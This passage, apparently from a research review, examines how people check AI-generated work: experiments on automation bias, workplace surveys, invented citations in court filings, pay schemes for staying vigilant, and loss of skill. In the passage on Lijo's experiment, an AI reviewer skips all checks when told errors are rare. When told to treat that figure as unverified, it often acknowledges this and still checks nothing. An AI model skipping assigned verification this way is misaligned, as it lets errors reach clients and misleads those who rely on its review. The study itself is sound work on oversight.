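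The procedure is also worse at catching the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, the procedure gave the right answer about 12 points less often than people with AI advice, and 17 points less often than people working alone. This is because, on a yes/no question, it rejects a wrong AI answer only if both the first and second person disagree with it. If each person would reject the wrong answer 70% of the time, the chance that both do is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. The overall gain in accuracy comes from the AI being right 77% of the time. A firm that wants the most accurate answers could sensibly use the procedure, but one that is mainly worried about the AI's errors should use another method, or at least have a second person check some of the answers the first person agrees with.

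A quicker compromise for the earnings briefs would be to have the analyst copy two or three figures from the filing before opening the draft. This takes a few minutes and ensures the analyst has read at least part of the filing without a number already in mind.

Other designs, which researchers call cognitive forcing, make people stop and think before accepting an answer. Liu cites a 2021 experiment in which cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance on AI, but warns that it may also lead people to reject useful corrections. Amoei and colleagues cite an older trial, without AI, in which it failed to reduce medical students' diagnostic errors.

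In the five experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with access to AI advice almost stopped saying they didn't know, although the advice was usually wrong. When the researchers paid people for accuracy, they asked for advice less and answered more accurately, but they still admitted ignorance far less often than people without the AI. If a firm relies on analysts to pass briefs they doubt to a colleague, a fluent AI answer may keep them from feeling any doubt.

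The evidence that training helps is weak so far. It includes the physicians who took a 20-hour course and Liu's study of 249 people who solved logic problems with AI advice, some of whom took a tutorial between two batches. The tutorial helped people who had misjudged their own performance judge it more accurately, but this apparently didn't help them identify which answers were wrong. On problems where the AI was wrong, the tutorial changed their accuracy by −1.4 percentage points (interval −8.9 to +6.0), so a small benefit is still possible but a large one is unlikely.

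A warning about a particular case may be more useful than a general one. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and a numerical rating averaged from three other types of language model. Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 points higher (interval 1.4 to 13.9).

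This result is encouraging, and three extra ratings cost little compared with paying for a doctor's time. But the score combines faulty and sound cases, and the trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure. The lights also depend on the other models detecting the error, and they may detect one that a researcher planted more easily than one they would have made themselves. A green light on a wrong diagnosis could also make a doctor less careful than having no light.

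Showing several candidate answers has given mixed results. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), an earlier study with a similar design to that of Shi and colleagues, showed people two candidates for items on which the model had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller rise could be chance. The candidates did no visible harm where the model was wrong, but 61% of people still adopted its suggestion in those cases.

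Shi and colleagues think showing people the AI's evidence without its verdict is more promising. They cite research in which fact-checkers relied on AI more appropriately when they saw its search results but not its conclusion. A tool for the briefs could open the filing at the right page and show the draft's revenue figure only after the analyst has read the figure in the filing. Unlike most of the other remedies, this approach makes checking quicker, but it would not help an analyst who reads the wrong column.

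### From an hour of rating to months of review

Shi and colleagues paid people $15 for a session they expected to last an hour. An analyst who checks briefs for a year has more at stake, knows the subject better and has much more time to learn how the AI fails. That learning depends largely on whether anyone reports which briefs were wrong.

Most experiments don't tell participants the right answers. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had one session of about 30 items and no practice, and only ten papers included any feedback on the right answers. When people got explanations from the AI but no feedback, they did 0.31 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. With both explanations and feedback,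 they did 0.30 better, although the interval for that estimate includes zero. None of the experiments varied feedback itself, so something else about those studies may explain the difference.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* found that people learned how far to trust an advisor only when the researchers told them the right answers. Without those answers, people found an advisor that had always been wrong as persuasive as one that had always been right.

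The pessimistic results may therefore apply to more offices than their artificial set-ups suggest. An analyst who approves a wrong figure hears about it only if a client complains or a colleague notices. After a year without hearing of any errors, the analyst has approved many briefs but had very little practice at recognising bad ones. Conditions in a firm that reports missed errors promptly are closer to those in the few studies with feedback, and to those in *Looks Fine to Me*, where programmers caught more defects after seeing their first results. The firm should focus its feedback on missed errors, though, because people in the image-search experiments were even less willing to report rare targets when they got feedback on every decision.

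Long experience with an AI can also leave people unprepared when it gets worse. In one of the studies that Liu reanalysed, people solved 30 chess problems with an AI. For one group, its advice was right 80% of the time for the first 20 problems and 20% of the time for the last ten. That group's share of good final moves fell from 70% just before the change to 21% in the next five problems, then recovered to 33% in the last five. Their first moves, made before seeing the advice, showed no such fall. Staff have far longer than ten problems to adapt, but a software update that makes the AI slightly worse is much harder to notice than a drop in accuracy from 80% to 20%.

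These percentages don't transfer well to everyday work. In several of these experiments, at least a quarter of the advice was wrong, and people usually miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. On the other hand, most of the tasks, such as rating a mammogram, called for judgement with no source to settle the answer. An analyst who can compare the AI's numbers with a filing can do much better than the 20.6% that Shi's committees achieved. Hour-long experiments also can't show how a year of reviewing affects someone's skill.

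A firm that already plants errors could use them to run its own experiment. The software could decide at random whether an analyst sees the draft before or after copying figures from the filing. The firm could then compare the share of planted errors caught in each condition, and how often analysts flag correct figures as wrong. To reliably distinguish a 60% catch rate from a 40% one, it would need roughly 100 planted errors in each condition, and more if the analysts differ much in ability.

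## Surveys, interviews and failures at work

Experiments show how people handle AI errors during about an hour with a researcher. Researchers and companies have studied ordinary jobs mostly by asking workers. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* is based on a survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. In *The Work AI Index 2026*, Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) surveyed office workers for Glean, which sells AI software to employers. The *AI Oversight Gap Report* comes from Resume Now, a company that helps people write CVs.

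| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne Business School | Employees, in a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries | They have used AI output in their work without evaluating it | 66% |
| Hinds and colleagues | AI users among 6,000 full-time workers in the US, UK and Australia | They sometimes deliver AI-assisted work they don't fully check | 39% |
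| Resume Now | More than 1,000 employed US adults | They rarely or only occasionally review AI output before using it | 35% |

These results can all be true at once. An analyst who approved one brief unread last spring and has checked every brief since belongs in the first row, might belong in the second and doesn't belong in the third. Asking whether people have ever skipped a check produces a high figure even when lapses are rare. If everyone skipped one check in a hundred at random, 63% would have skipped at least one after using AI a hundred times. The 66% could therefore come from a workforce that nearly always checks or from one that hardly ever does.

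The Resume Now result is more useful to a manager because it covers frequency, although each respondent decides what "occasionally" means. None of the three figures shows how well people check. The analyst who skims a brief for six minutes could honestly say that they review every draft. Skipping a check is also not always a mistake, since nobody needs to verify an AI's suggested title for a team meeting.

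People may also understate their lapses. Hinds and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may give answers that make them look good, or misremember what they did.

Headlines can be much stronger than any of these results. *'This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem'* (Cawley, 2026), a story on the technology site TechRadar, had a headline claiming that "barely any workers" verify what AI tells them. But if 35% of workers rarely or only occasionally review AI output, up to 65% could be reviewing it more often.

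### Where the 6.4 hours go

Hinds and colleagues found that workers spend 6.4 hours a week "botsitting", their word for the work of making AI usable. Only about a third of that time is spent checking AI output.

| Activity | Hours a week |
|---|---|
| Giving the AI information it needs | 2.3 |
| Supervising its outputs | 2.2 |
| Finding and fixing the cause of a bad output | 1.7 |
| Other work, such as cleaning up after colleagues or switching tools | 0.2 |

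The survey ran in December 2025 and January 2026, with 3,000 respondents in the US and 1,500 each in the UK and Australia. All worked at least 30 hours a week, mostly on a computer. The sample matched the national populations by age, gender and income, but it had higher shares of senior staff, technology workers and AI users than the workforce as a whole. Hinds and colleagues report that their main findings hold after adjusting for such differences.

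Their most alarming figure is that 69% of AI users admit to "botshitting". They define this as delivering AI-generated work that one hasn't verified, doesn't fully understand or can't stand behind, but they also count people who use AI tools their employer hasn't approved and people who have blamed AI for their own mistakes. The 69% would therefore include an analyst who checks every figure in an unapproved chatbot's draft.

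The separate results show that about 41% sometimes deliver work they couldn't explain if asked, and 12% knowingly deliver AI output they believe is wrong. Training and attention can't solve the second problem, because these people have already noticed that something is wrong. They may have no time to fix it, or no reason to. The 12% figure is hard to interpret, though, because Hinds and colleagues elsewhere describe the same group as using output they know is "flawed", which could mean a wrong revenue figure or a clumsy sentence.

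Among people who use AI for at least half of their working time, 54% say they sometimes deliver work they can't explain, compared with 24% of those who use it for less than a fifth. Heavy use may make people careless, but it also gives them more chances to deliver such work at least once. Hinds and colleagues plan to follow workers over time, which would help separate the two explanations.

Reported checking also varies by industry. In professional services, which includes law and accounting, 28% of people say they sometimes don't fully check their work, compared with 32% in healthcare and 42% in construction. People may check more where mistakes are more serious.

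The sponsor's interests matter most for claims about causes. Glean's *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026), the press release for the survey, attributes much of the lost time to a lack of context, and Glean sells software that gives AI tools access to company information. The data are consistent with that explanation: where workers can't get the information they need through their AI tools, 54% deliver work they can't explain, compared with 26% elsewhere. But an employer with badly organised information may also have unrealistic deadlines or poor training, and new software wouldn't fix those.

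A British survey found a similar amount of checking but much less use of AI. Onrec's *AI mistrust is making work slower not faster* reports results from UnlikelyAI, another AI company. Respondents estimated that employees in their organisation spend 2 hours 41 minutes a week using AI and 2 hours 30 minutes checking or redoing its work. That is 56 minutes for every hour of use. The equivalent figure from Hinds and colleagues is about 21 minutes of supervising for every hour spent producing work with AI.

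The two figures differ partly because the British one includes redoing work. The British respondents were also estimating what employees across their organisation do, which few people can know accurately. Neither ratio is a reliable basis for an employer's staffing levels.

More time spent checking isn't necessarily a bad sign. Workers who said AI had improved both their productivity and the quality of their work spent 40% of their AI time on botsitting, compared with 33% for those who had gained least. The workers who gained more may be more careful, or they may use AI for work that needs more checking.

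### Opinions about checking

Most workers in one survey wanted people to review or oversee AI. HRD's *Less than 1 in 5 workers trust AI without human oversight* describes the survey, which was sponsored by the outsourcing company Connext Global and covered 1,000 American adults who use AI in their daily work. Of these, 17% said AI could run with minimal human involvement, 35% wanted light review, and 35% wanted dedicated oversight.

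People can sincerely believe that AI outputs need checking and still not check them. An analyst may believe that every brief needs careful review but approve forty a day to meet a quota. Staff who are asked whether AI needs oversight will know to say yes, so a firm can't tell from their answers whether they check.

Even questions about behaviour can produce very different results. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *Workplace Trust in AI*, 97% of workers first rely on their own judgement, or on colleagues or managers, when making a work decision. Hinds and colleagues found that 48% turn to AI before trying to solve a problem themselves. The samples differ, and so do the questions. Someone might ask a chatbot to work out why a spreadsheet shows an error, yet consult a colleague about whether to drop a supplier. The phrase "making a decision" also makes people think of important choices, where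 they may be more cautious.

Researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University reduced this problem in 2025 by asking about particular tasks. They surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who gave 936 examples of using generative AI in their jobs and described whether and how they had thought critically in each. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while people with more confidence in their own ability reported more.

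This pattern fits the experiments in which experts were harder to mislead, but the survey doesn't show that confidence in AI causes people to think less. People may think less about easy tasks because the AI usually gets those right. The survey also relied on people's own accounts of their thinking and didn't test whether they had caught any errors. Its method of asking about specific work is still worth copying, because a manager will learn more by asking an analyst how they checked this morning's brief than how often they check briefs.

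### Reviewers who "let it go"

Interviews can help explain why competent people stop checking AI outputs. Tate and Yang, information management researchers at Victoria University of Wellington in New Zealand, drew on an industry panel and conversations with organisations in *'Like drinking from a firehose'*.

They describe a new division of labour. "Content creators", who know how to prompt an AI model, produce proposals and reports in fields where they may lack expertise. "Content reviewers", who are experts in the subject, then have to fix errors, remove invented statements and take responsibility for the result. A creator can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, while the reviewer needs hours to read and correct it.

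Tate and Yang say creators used to do about 80% of the work on an advanced draft and reviewers about 20%, and that these shares have now reversed. The shares alone don't show that reviewers are overloaded. If a report once took 32 hours to write and eight to review, and now takes half an hour to write and eight to review, the reviewer's share has risen from 20% to 94% but the reviewing time hasn't changed. The overload comes from the number of reports, because a reviewer who used to receive one a week and now receives six has 48 hours of reviewing to do at eight hours each.

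Some reviewers are experts with formal responsibility for the work but lack time, and cope by letting problems go. Tate and Yang warn that organisations could end up short of skill as well. If exhausted experts resign, their employers may replace them with junior staff who trust AI more and approve its work faster. Bosch and colleagues based their health check on interviews with senior practitioners, most of whom also described organisations doing little to develop new expertise.

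Planned job cuts could make the overload worse. A senior manager at a large multinational told Tate and Yang that the company aimed to cut its engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months. If the smaller team used AI to produce the same amount of code and people still reviewed all of it, each remaining engineer would have four times as much to review.

Tate and Yang don't say in their comment piece how many people or organisations they spoke to. Their account is good evidence that some expert reviewers knowingly let work through, which a survey about skills would miss. It can't show how common this is, and people with a bad experience of AI may be more willing to talk about it.

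Reviewers may have less to check if they step in earlier. Gan and Gan report that Dhanorkar and colleagues (2026) interviewed software developers and found that overseeing an AI agent involves planning and monitoring as well as review, and that code written by agents can be hard to check. A developer who tells the agent in advance which files it is allowed to edit, and stops it when it starts on the wrong problem, may have only a small change to review.

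Surveys that ask only whether people review AI output before using it would miss the first two steps. Some of the 2.3 hours a week that workers spend giving AI information may also prevent errors. For example, if the analyst tells the model to take revenue from the three-month column, the analyst will have fewer mistaken year-to-date totals to find later.

### Believing one can prove the answer

Workers who check conscientiously may still overestimate what they can verify. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, 2026) studied this among students and academic staff at a German technical university. They ran three rounds of a questionnaire over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. In each round, participants worked on four mathematical problems and could use ChatGPT. Those who used it said whether they thought the solution was correct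 and whether they could prove it.

| Problem | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Simple percentage | 95.2% |
| Right-angled triangle | 81.0% |
| Combinatorics and probability | 66.7% |
| Finding the best solution under several constraints | 47.8% |

On the hardest problem, confidence that the solution was correct was about 82%, which was 34.6 percentage points higher than accuracy. Confidence in being able to prove the solution was 13.8 points lower, at about 69%, but still some 21 points above accuracy.

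The drop from 82% to 69% is mildly encouraging, because it suggests that some people knew they were trusting an answer they couldn't verify. A reviewer who knows this can ask a colleague for help. The remaining 21 points are more worrying, because a person who wrongly believes they can prove an answer has no reason to ask.

The exact gap between confidence and accuracy is uncertain. Only people who had used ChatGPT rated their confidence, so the two figures may describe different groups. The number of respondents also seems to have varied between problems, since 95.2% corresponds to 20 of 21 people and 47.8% to 11 of 23. With groups this small, one person changes a result by more than four percentage points.

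The study also can't show what AI contributed, because accuracy would normally fall as problems get harder and no comparison group worked without AI. Daily AI use rose from 52.4% of participants in the first round to 95.7% in the third, but some people left the study and others joined, so part of the rise may come from the change in participants. Hümmer and colleagues call the study an exploratory pilot and warn that its results may not apply to workplaces where mistakes have serious consequences.

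An employer could measure at little cost whether its analysts are overconfident when they check its own briefs. During a test with planted errors, analysts could say how sure they are that each brief they approve is sound. If they are 90% sure on average but only 70% of the approved briefs are sound, they are overconfident by 20 percentage points.

### Twice as many reviewers

Some organisations respond to a growing workload by assigning more reviewers. Records from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, show why the number of reviewers can be misleading. ICLR reviewers write individual assessments of each paper. Area chairs then reconcile them and help decide which papers to accept.

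Gan and Gan found that ICLR, a large machine learning conference, received 59.8% more submissions in 2025 than in 2024. Its list of reviewers more than doubled, so the average number of submissions per reviewer fell by at least a fifth. But the number of area chairs rose by only 31.9%, and submissions per area chair rose from 11.6 to 14.1. An area chair with the same total hours would have had about 18% less time for each paper. The same pattern appeared at NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference.

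The larger list doesn't establish that reviewing improved. It grew in the first year of a rule that required authors to review other people's papers but didn't apply to area chairs. People required to review may be less careful or know less about the subject than volunteers, though the figures can't show whether this was the case.

These people were reviewing research papers, not AI output, but the same arithmetic would apply to the earnings briefs. Suppose the firm goes from five analysts to ten while one senior accountant still settles every doubtful figure. The firm can say it has doubled its reviewers, but if the new analysts raise as many doubts as the old ones, the accountant has twice as many to settle and may start settling them without opening the filing.

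Gan and Gan suggest testing whether reviewers detect errors and recording which production and checking tasks people still do after an organisation introduces AI. The record would show who gets practice, but not how well they do the tasks.

### Two court filings and a government report

Failures that become public can show which part of a check went wrong. Invented legal citations are among the clearest examples, because it is clear from court rules who was responsible. In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing must first make a reasonable inquiry into whether the law supports it.

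In *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in 2023, a lawyer used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim against an airline. The resulting filing cited court decisions that didn't exist. The lawyer wasn't admitted to that court, so a colleague signed the filing. The judge found that the colleague hadn't read any of the cited cases. The colleague had relied on the work of the first lawyer, whom he had known for more than 25 years.

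The colleague had the authority to refuse to sign, and reading cases is an ordinary legal skill. He failed mainly because he didn't engage with the filing. He judged it by its author, as overloaded reviewers sometimes do, and didn't know that much of the research came from a chatbot.

The lawyer who used ChatGPT failed differently, because he ran a check but didn't know enough to understand the result. He testified that he had looked for one of the cases and couldn't find it, but assumed it was unpublished or hard to access because he didn't think ChatGPT could make a case up. His firm's research service also had limited coverage of federal cases. In *Looks Fine to Me*, some programmers similarly produced evidence of a defect without recognising it. A short lesson on invented citations might have been enough for this lawyer, whereas his colleague needed to open the cases.

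In a second case, several people responsible for a court filing all failed to check it. Hinds and colleagues describe a 2025 lawsuit against Walmart in which the plaintiffs' lawyers filed a motion citing eight invented cases. One lawyer had used an AI tool, and the rest of the team approved the motion without noticing the false citations. A federal judge in Wyoming fined the lawyer who drafted it $3,000 and two colleagues whose signatures were on it $1,000 each.

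Hinds and colleagues think everyone presumably assumed somebody else had checked. If so, the extra signatures made the motion look better reviewed without adding any checks. Gaube and colleagues identified this danger in the hiring system with two overseers. Lack of skill is a less convincing explanation here than in the New York case, because by 2025 lawyers had seen two years of publicity about invented citations.

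The cause is harder to establish when no individual had to sign off on the checking. In 2025 Deloitte Australia agreed to repay part of a fee of about A$440,000 for a government report that contained references to non-existent works and an invented quotation from a court judgment. A University of Sydney academic noticed the problem partly because the report credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of. His knowledge of the field let him spot the false reference, but Deloitte could have found it by looking up each one. An outsider can't tell whether staff were inattentive, short of time or never clearly assigned the job without knowing who was supposed to check the references and how much time they had.

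All three were failures of bounded checks, and they are probably easier to discover than most errors that reviewers miss. Opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look up every citation, but nobody is paid to find mistakes in the analyst's briefs after they go out.

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from such cases without knowing how many filings lawyers prepared with AI, how many contained invented citations and how many of those somebody corrected in time. In the survey by Hinds and colleagues, 77% of workers said they had corrected or redone AI-assisted work in the past month, and few of those corrections would appear in a court record or a newspaper.

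A firm can keep a better record of its own work by having analysts log each error they correct before a brief goes out. If they log 30 errors in a month and clients later report two more, the firm knows that its analysts caught 30 of the 32 known errors. To estimate how many errors nobody noticed, it also needs to plant errors and see how many the analysts catch, or thoroughly check a sample of briefs a second time.

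## Whether effort and skill last as AI improves

A firm can know how many errors its analysts catch this year without knowing how many they will catch next year. If the AI improves, wrong figures become rarer, so analysts have less reason to look for them and less practice at finding them. Analysts can resume checking right away if they have only stopped looking, but they need retraining if they have lost the skill.

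### When a full check pays

Comparing all nine figures in a brief with the filings is worthwhile when

error rate × cost of a missed error > cost of checking

In Lijo's October 2026 experiment, looking up each figure took three minutes and a full check took 27, while a missed error meant a loss of ten hours (600 minutes). Checking therefore saves time on average only if more than 4.5% of briefs are wrong (27/600). Skipping the check loses an average of 60 minutes per brief if one brief in ten is wrong, but only six if one in a hundred is.

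This calculation assumes that a full check catches every error. If it caught four in five, the break-even rate would be 5.6%. The calculation also counts everyone's lost time, and the analyst may lose only a little of it. If a missed error took up ten hours of the firm's time but only one hour of the analyst's, spent apologising, the analyst's break-even rate would be 27/60, or 45%. At error rates between 4.5% and 45%, checking would save the firm time on average, but the analyst would have no selfish reason to do it.

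Lijo gave an AI reviewer the three-minute and ten-hour times and told it how often the drafts were wrong. In nearly every review, it checked either all nine figures or none. At a stated error rate of 2%, it checked none in three-quarters of reviews. At 5%, just above break-even, it checked all nine in 54% of reviews, and at 10% and above it always checked all nine.

When Lijo understated the error rate tenfold, the AI reviewer saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief, but the errors it let through led to an average loss of 135 minutes. Telling the AI to treat the stated record as unverified made little difference. In 26 of the 40 reviews with that instruction, it called the stated rate unverified and then checked nothing.

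Lijo tested an AI rather than people. The AI's instructions stated its costs, whereas an analyst has to guess them and may also check because of pride or habit. There is some evidence that people economise on effort too. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which participants made less effort when they saw confident AI predictions. Participants also gave the predictions too little weight, so people can reduce their effort even when they trust the AI less than they should.

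A better AI might not reduce the number of errors that reach clients. In Lijo's search model, a sensible reviewer responds to a lower error rate by stopping the check sooner. With the costs Lijo uses, about 0.85% of drafts reach clients with an error whether 10% or 2% of them were wrong to begin with, so the better AI saves time but leaves quality unchanged. This doesn't apply to the nine figures, because an analyst can check them all.

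Sometimes a firm should stop checking AI outputs. Lijo planted all the errors in the test, and the AI model that drafted the briefs made none of its own in 140 briefs, so its error rate is below about 2.1% with 95% confidence. A firm with the same costs could skip the check, and would need only about 67 error-free briefs in a row to justify doing so. But someone has to check those 67 briefs properly, and check another batch when the model or the type of company changes.

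A more accurate AI can also create more work for reviewers if it leads people to produce more. If the error rate halves from 2% to 1% while the firm goes from 1,000 briefs a month to 3,000, the number of wrong briefs rises from 20 to 30. *Flow-by-Flow* calculates that if the reviewing load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays an overload by only 2.6 years. It therefore proposes limiting how much work enters review. The argument is about places like patent offices, where anyone can submit an application. A firm has less excuse for overloading its reviewers, because it decides how much work to produce.

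### Paying people to stay vigilant

An employer could try to motivate the analyst to check AI outputs by paying for accuracy. But Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School found that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable, according to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*.

For example, suppose an analyst earns a bonus for each correct brief, and a full check costs them $20 worth of effort and always catches the error. If one brief in ten is wrong, checking raises the chance of earning the bonus from 90% to 100%, so the bonus has to be at least $200 to make checking worthwhile. If one in a hundred is wrong, it has to be at least $2,000, and at one in a thousand, $20,000. Nearly all of that money goes on briefs that were already correct before the check.

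*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves more generally that no payment rule based only on the accuracy of the finished work avoids the problem, even if it uses spot checks or bonuses for a high overall score. More complicated rules may slow the growth in pay, but pay still rises without limit as the error rate approaches zero.

The proof assumes that workers know the AI's error rate, care only about money and effort, and can't be fined. Real analysts may check the AI's output because they would be ashamed to send a client a wrong number. But organisations would be unwise to rely on shame alone, and the proof does rule out the tempting policy of paying for results and assuming that checking will follow.

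Yin and colleagues propose paying analysts to correct planted errors instead. If the firm plants errors in 5% of briefs and pays $400 for each one corrected, an analyst who checks every brief fully earns an average of $20 per brief, enough to compensate for the effort. This stays true however accurate the AI becomes, because the firm decides how many errors to plant. Analysts have to supply the right figure to earn the bonus, so they can't earn it by rejecting everything. Like any test with planted errors, the scheme fails if analysts can tell the planted errors from real ones.

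This casts some doubt on the advice in Deloitte-HKU Lab's *The Verification Shift* (2026). The paper argues, reasonably, that a reviewer rewarded for speed will rubber-stamp work, and concludes that organisations should hold reviewers accountable when missed errors later lead to rework or client complaints. That may be enough if errors are common, but if one brief in a thousand is wrong, an analyst who never checks could go for months without a complaint.

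Employers may decide that vigilance costs too much. According to Wharton, they might then limit their use of AI, rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. An earlier model by Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, likewise predicts that people working with a very good algorithm can do worse than people working with a poorer one.

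Planting errors could keep people alert without letting more real ones through, so deliberately choosing a worse tool seems a strange solution. Wharton's other suggestion is better: use AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know where to look for errors. If the model always copies net income correctly but often confuses quarterly revenue with the year-to-date total, an analyst can check three figures instead of nine.

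### Careful jobs and quick jobs

Fahn and Li, economists at the University of Hong Kong, argue that employers judge people by visible work, such as finished reports and slides, which AI makes easy to produce. Verification still takes time and produces little that employers can see, so people do too little of it. Fahn and Li want firms to make catching subtle errors a path to promotion, and to move some verification earlier by specifying what counts as correct before the AI starts.

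If firms do neither, Fahn and Li expect them to break jobs into standard pieces that are easy to measure. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, give a formal model of how this could happen. A worker can be careful, which always produces good work, or quick, which produces good work only some of the time. The firm can't see which the worker chose, so it pays only for good work. To make carefulness worthwhile, it must pay at least

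(cost of careful work − cost of quick work) ÷ (chance that quick work fails)

The model assumes AI makes both kinds of work easier, but quick work more so. In the following invented example, a good brief is worth $1,000 to the firm, quick work fails one time in five, and the analyst has no better job to go to.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of careful work to the analyst | $100 | $90 |
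| Cost of quick work to the analyst | $60 | $20 |
| Pay needed for careful work | $200 | $350 |
| Firm's profit from careful work | $800 | $650 |
| Firm's average profit from quick work | $740 | $780 |

Before AI, the firm prefers careful work and pays $200 for it. With AI, careful work takes the analyst less effort, but quick work has become so easy that the firm would have to pay $350 to get careful work. The firm settles for quick work at $20 a brief, and one brief in five is now bad. The analyst loses the $100 by which their pay exceeded the dollar value of their effort, and the firm earns $20 less than before AI.

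The result depends on the assumption that AI helps most with quick work. Fahn and colleagues base this assumption on studies in which AI mainly helped people reach an acceptable standard. A tool that helps more with careful work could have the opposite effect. For example, software that opens each filing at the right line makes careful checking easier but doesn't help an analyst who wasn't going to open the filing. The result also weakens if analysts have good job offers elsewhere, because the firm then has to pay them well whether they work quickly or carefully.

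### How a better checker can leave people less skilled

Even a well-paid and diligent analyst needs the skill to recognise errors. Gan and Gan model how that skill changes when an organisation also has an automated checker. In the model, people lose some skill each period and regain it through practice or training. The organisation chooses how much of each to pay for.

People's skill and the checker both add evidence about whether an item is faulty. Gan and Gan measure each contribution as d′², using tests with planted errors. With their weakest checker, raising people's skill from 2 to 3 on this scale increases detection from about 68% to 76%. With their best checker, the same improvement increases it only from 99.6% to 99.7%. An organisation with the best checker therefore has little reason to pay for the extra skill, unless it expects the checker to fail.

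The table gives their simulated results for three organisations after the checker has worked for a long time. The false-alarm rate is always 5%.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while it works | When it first fails | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
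| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

People with no training for the task would detect 12.6% of errors. The staff with the best checker miss nearly four errors in five in the first period, so they have lost most of their advantage over untrained people. They recover fairly quickly because the organisation starts retraining at once.

These organisations lose skill even though each one bears all the harm from its errors and foresees the loss. Starting from the same level of skill, the organisation with the best checker has 62% lower costs than the one with the weakest. Averaged over working periods and outages, it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest checker. During outages, though, it misses more, 41.3% compared with 23.0%. Organisations that bear only part of the harm keep even less skill. With the intermediate checker, an organisation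 that bears 30% of the harm would detect 23% of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50% if it bore all of the harm.

In the model, the organisation with the best checker can prevent the worst outcome by always keeping enough skill to detect half of all errors without the checker. This raises its costs by about 15%, but they remain less than half those of the organisation with the weakest checker. So an organisation can have both a good checker and competent people, though it may have to decide deliberately to keep its people competent.

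The percentages come from invented inputs, and the mechanism doesn't apply to every tool, since some checkers make expertise more valuable instead of replacing it. A training programme could also replace the practice people lose when a checker takes over routine work. Gan and Gan cite a review in which medical simulation with deliberate practice outperformed traditional clinical training for specific skills.

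### How much skill to keep in reserve

Retraining takes time, so a promise to retrain doesn't help with decisions people have to make in the meantime. Gan and Gan work out how much skill an organisation needs at the start of an outage. In their example, the task requires a skill level of 1, people lose 10% of their skill each period, and new training starts to help four periods after the outage begins.

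If people start at exactly 1, their skill falls to 0.90, then 0.81, then 0.729 before the training takes effect. To still have 1 at the fourth decision, they must start with

1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1.372

A firm that wants to detect at least 90% of errors throughout an outage needs people who can detect more than that on the first day. In Gan and Gan's model, a team that starts at 90% would fall to about 81% by the fourth decision. To stay at 90%, it would have to start at about 96%.

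A firm can keep a smaller reserve if trained people are already due to arrive, if the outage ends sooner, or if checking by hand during the outage keeps people in practice. It needs a larger one if experienced staff are leaving. The 10% loss and the four-period delay are assumptions. A firm would have to estimate its own loss from repeated tests, and its own delay from how long new analysts take to become competent.

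Keeping the reserve requires practice. *The Institutional Window* (2026) discusses how much practice is needed, using a result from Singh and colleagues called the reliability paradox. In their model, people learn only from cases where the AI fails, so as failures become rarer, people must work on a larger share of cases themselves to stay equally skilled. If they learn from failures as fast as they forget without practice, they need to work on about 91% of cases when the AI fails 10% of the time, and 99% when it fails 1% of the time. For radiology, *The Institutional Window* puts the share at more than nine cases in ten, which would defeat the purpose of buying the AI.

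These shares are so high mainly because the model assumes that checking a correct output teaches nothing. *The Institutional Window* also considers the case where it teaches something, and correctly finds that the paradox survives unless people learn as much from correct outputs as from failures. But the paradox becomes much less alarming. If checking a correct output teaches half as much as checking a failure, the required share is about 65% when the AI fails 10% of the time and 66% when it fails 1% of the time. An analyst who reads the filing for every brief probably learns something from the sound ones. Planted errors would also help, because they give people failures to learn from when the AI makes few.

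### Colonoscopies without AI

The most widely discussed evidence of people losing skill through using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths, and then used it on some days but not others. It compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

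Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before (226 of 795) and 22.4% afterwards (145 of 648). The drop of 6.0 percentage points has a 95% interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

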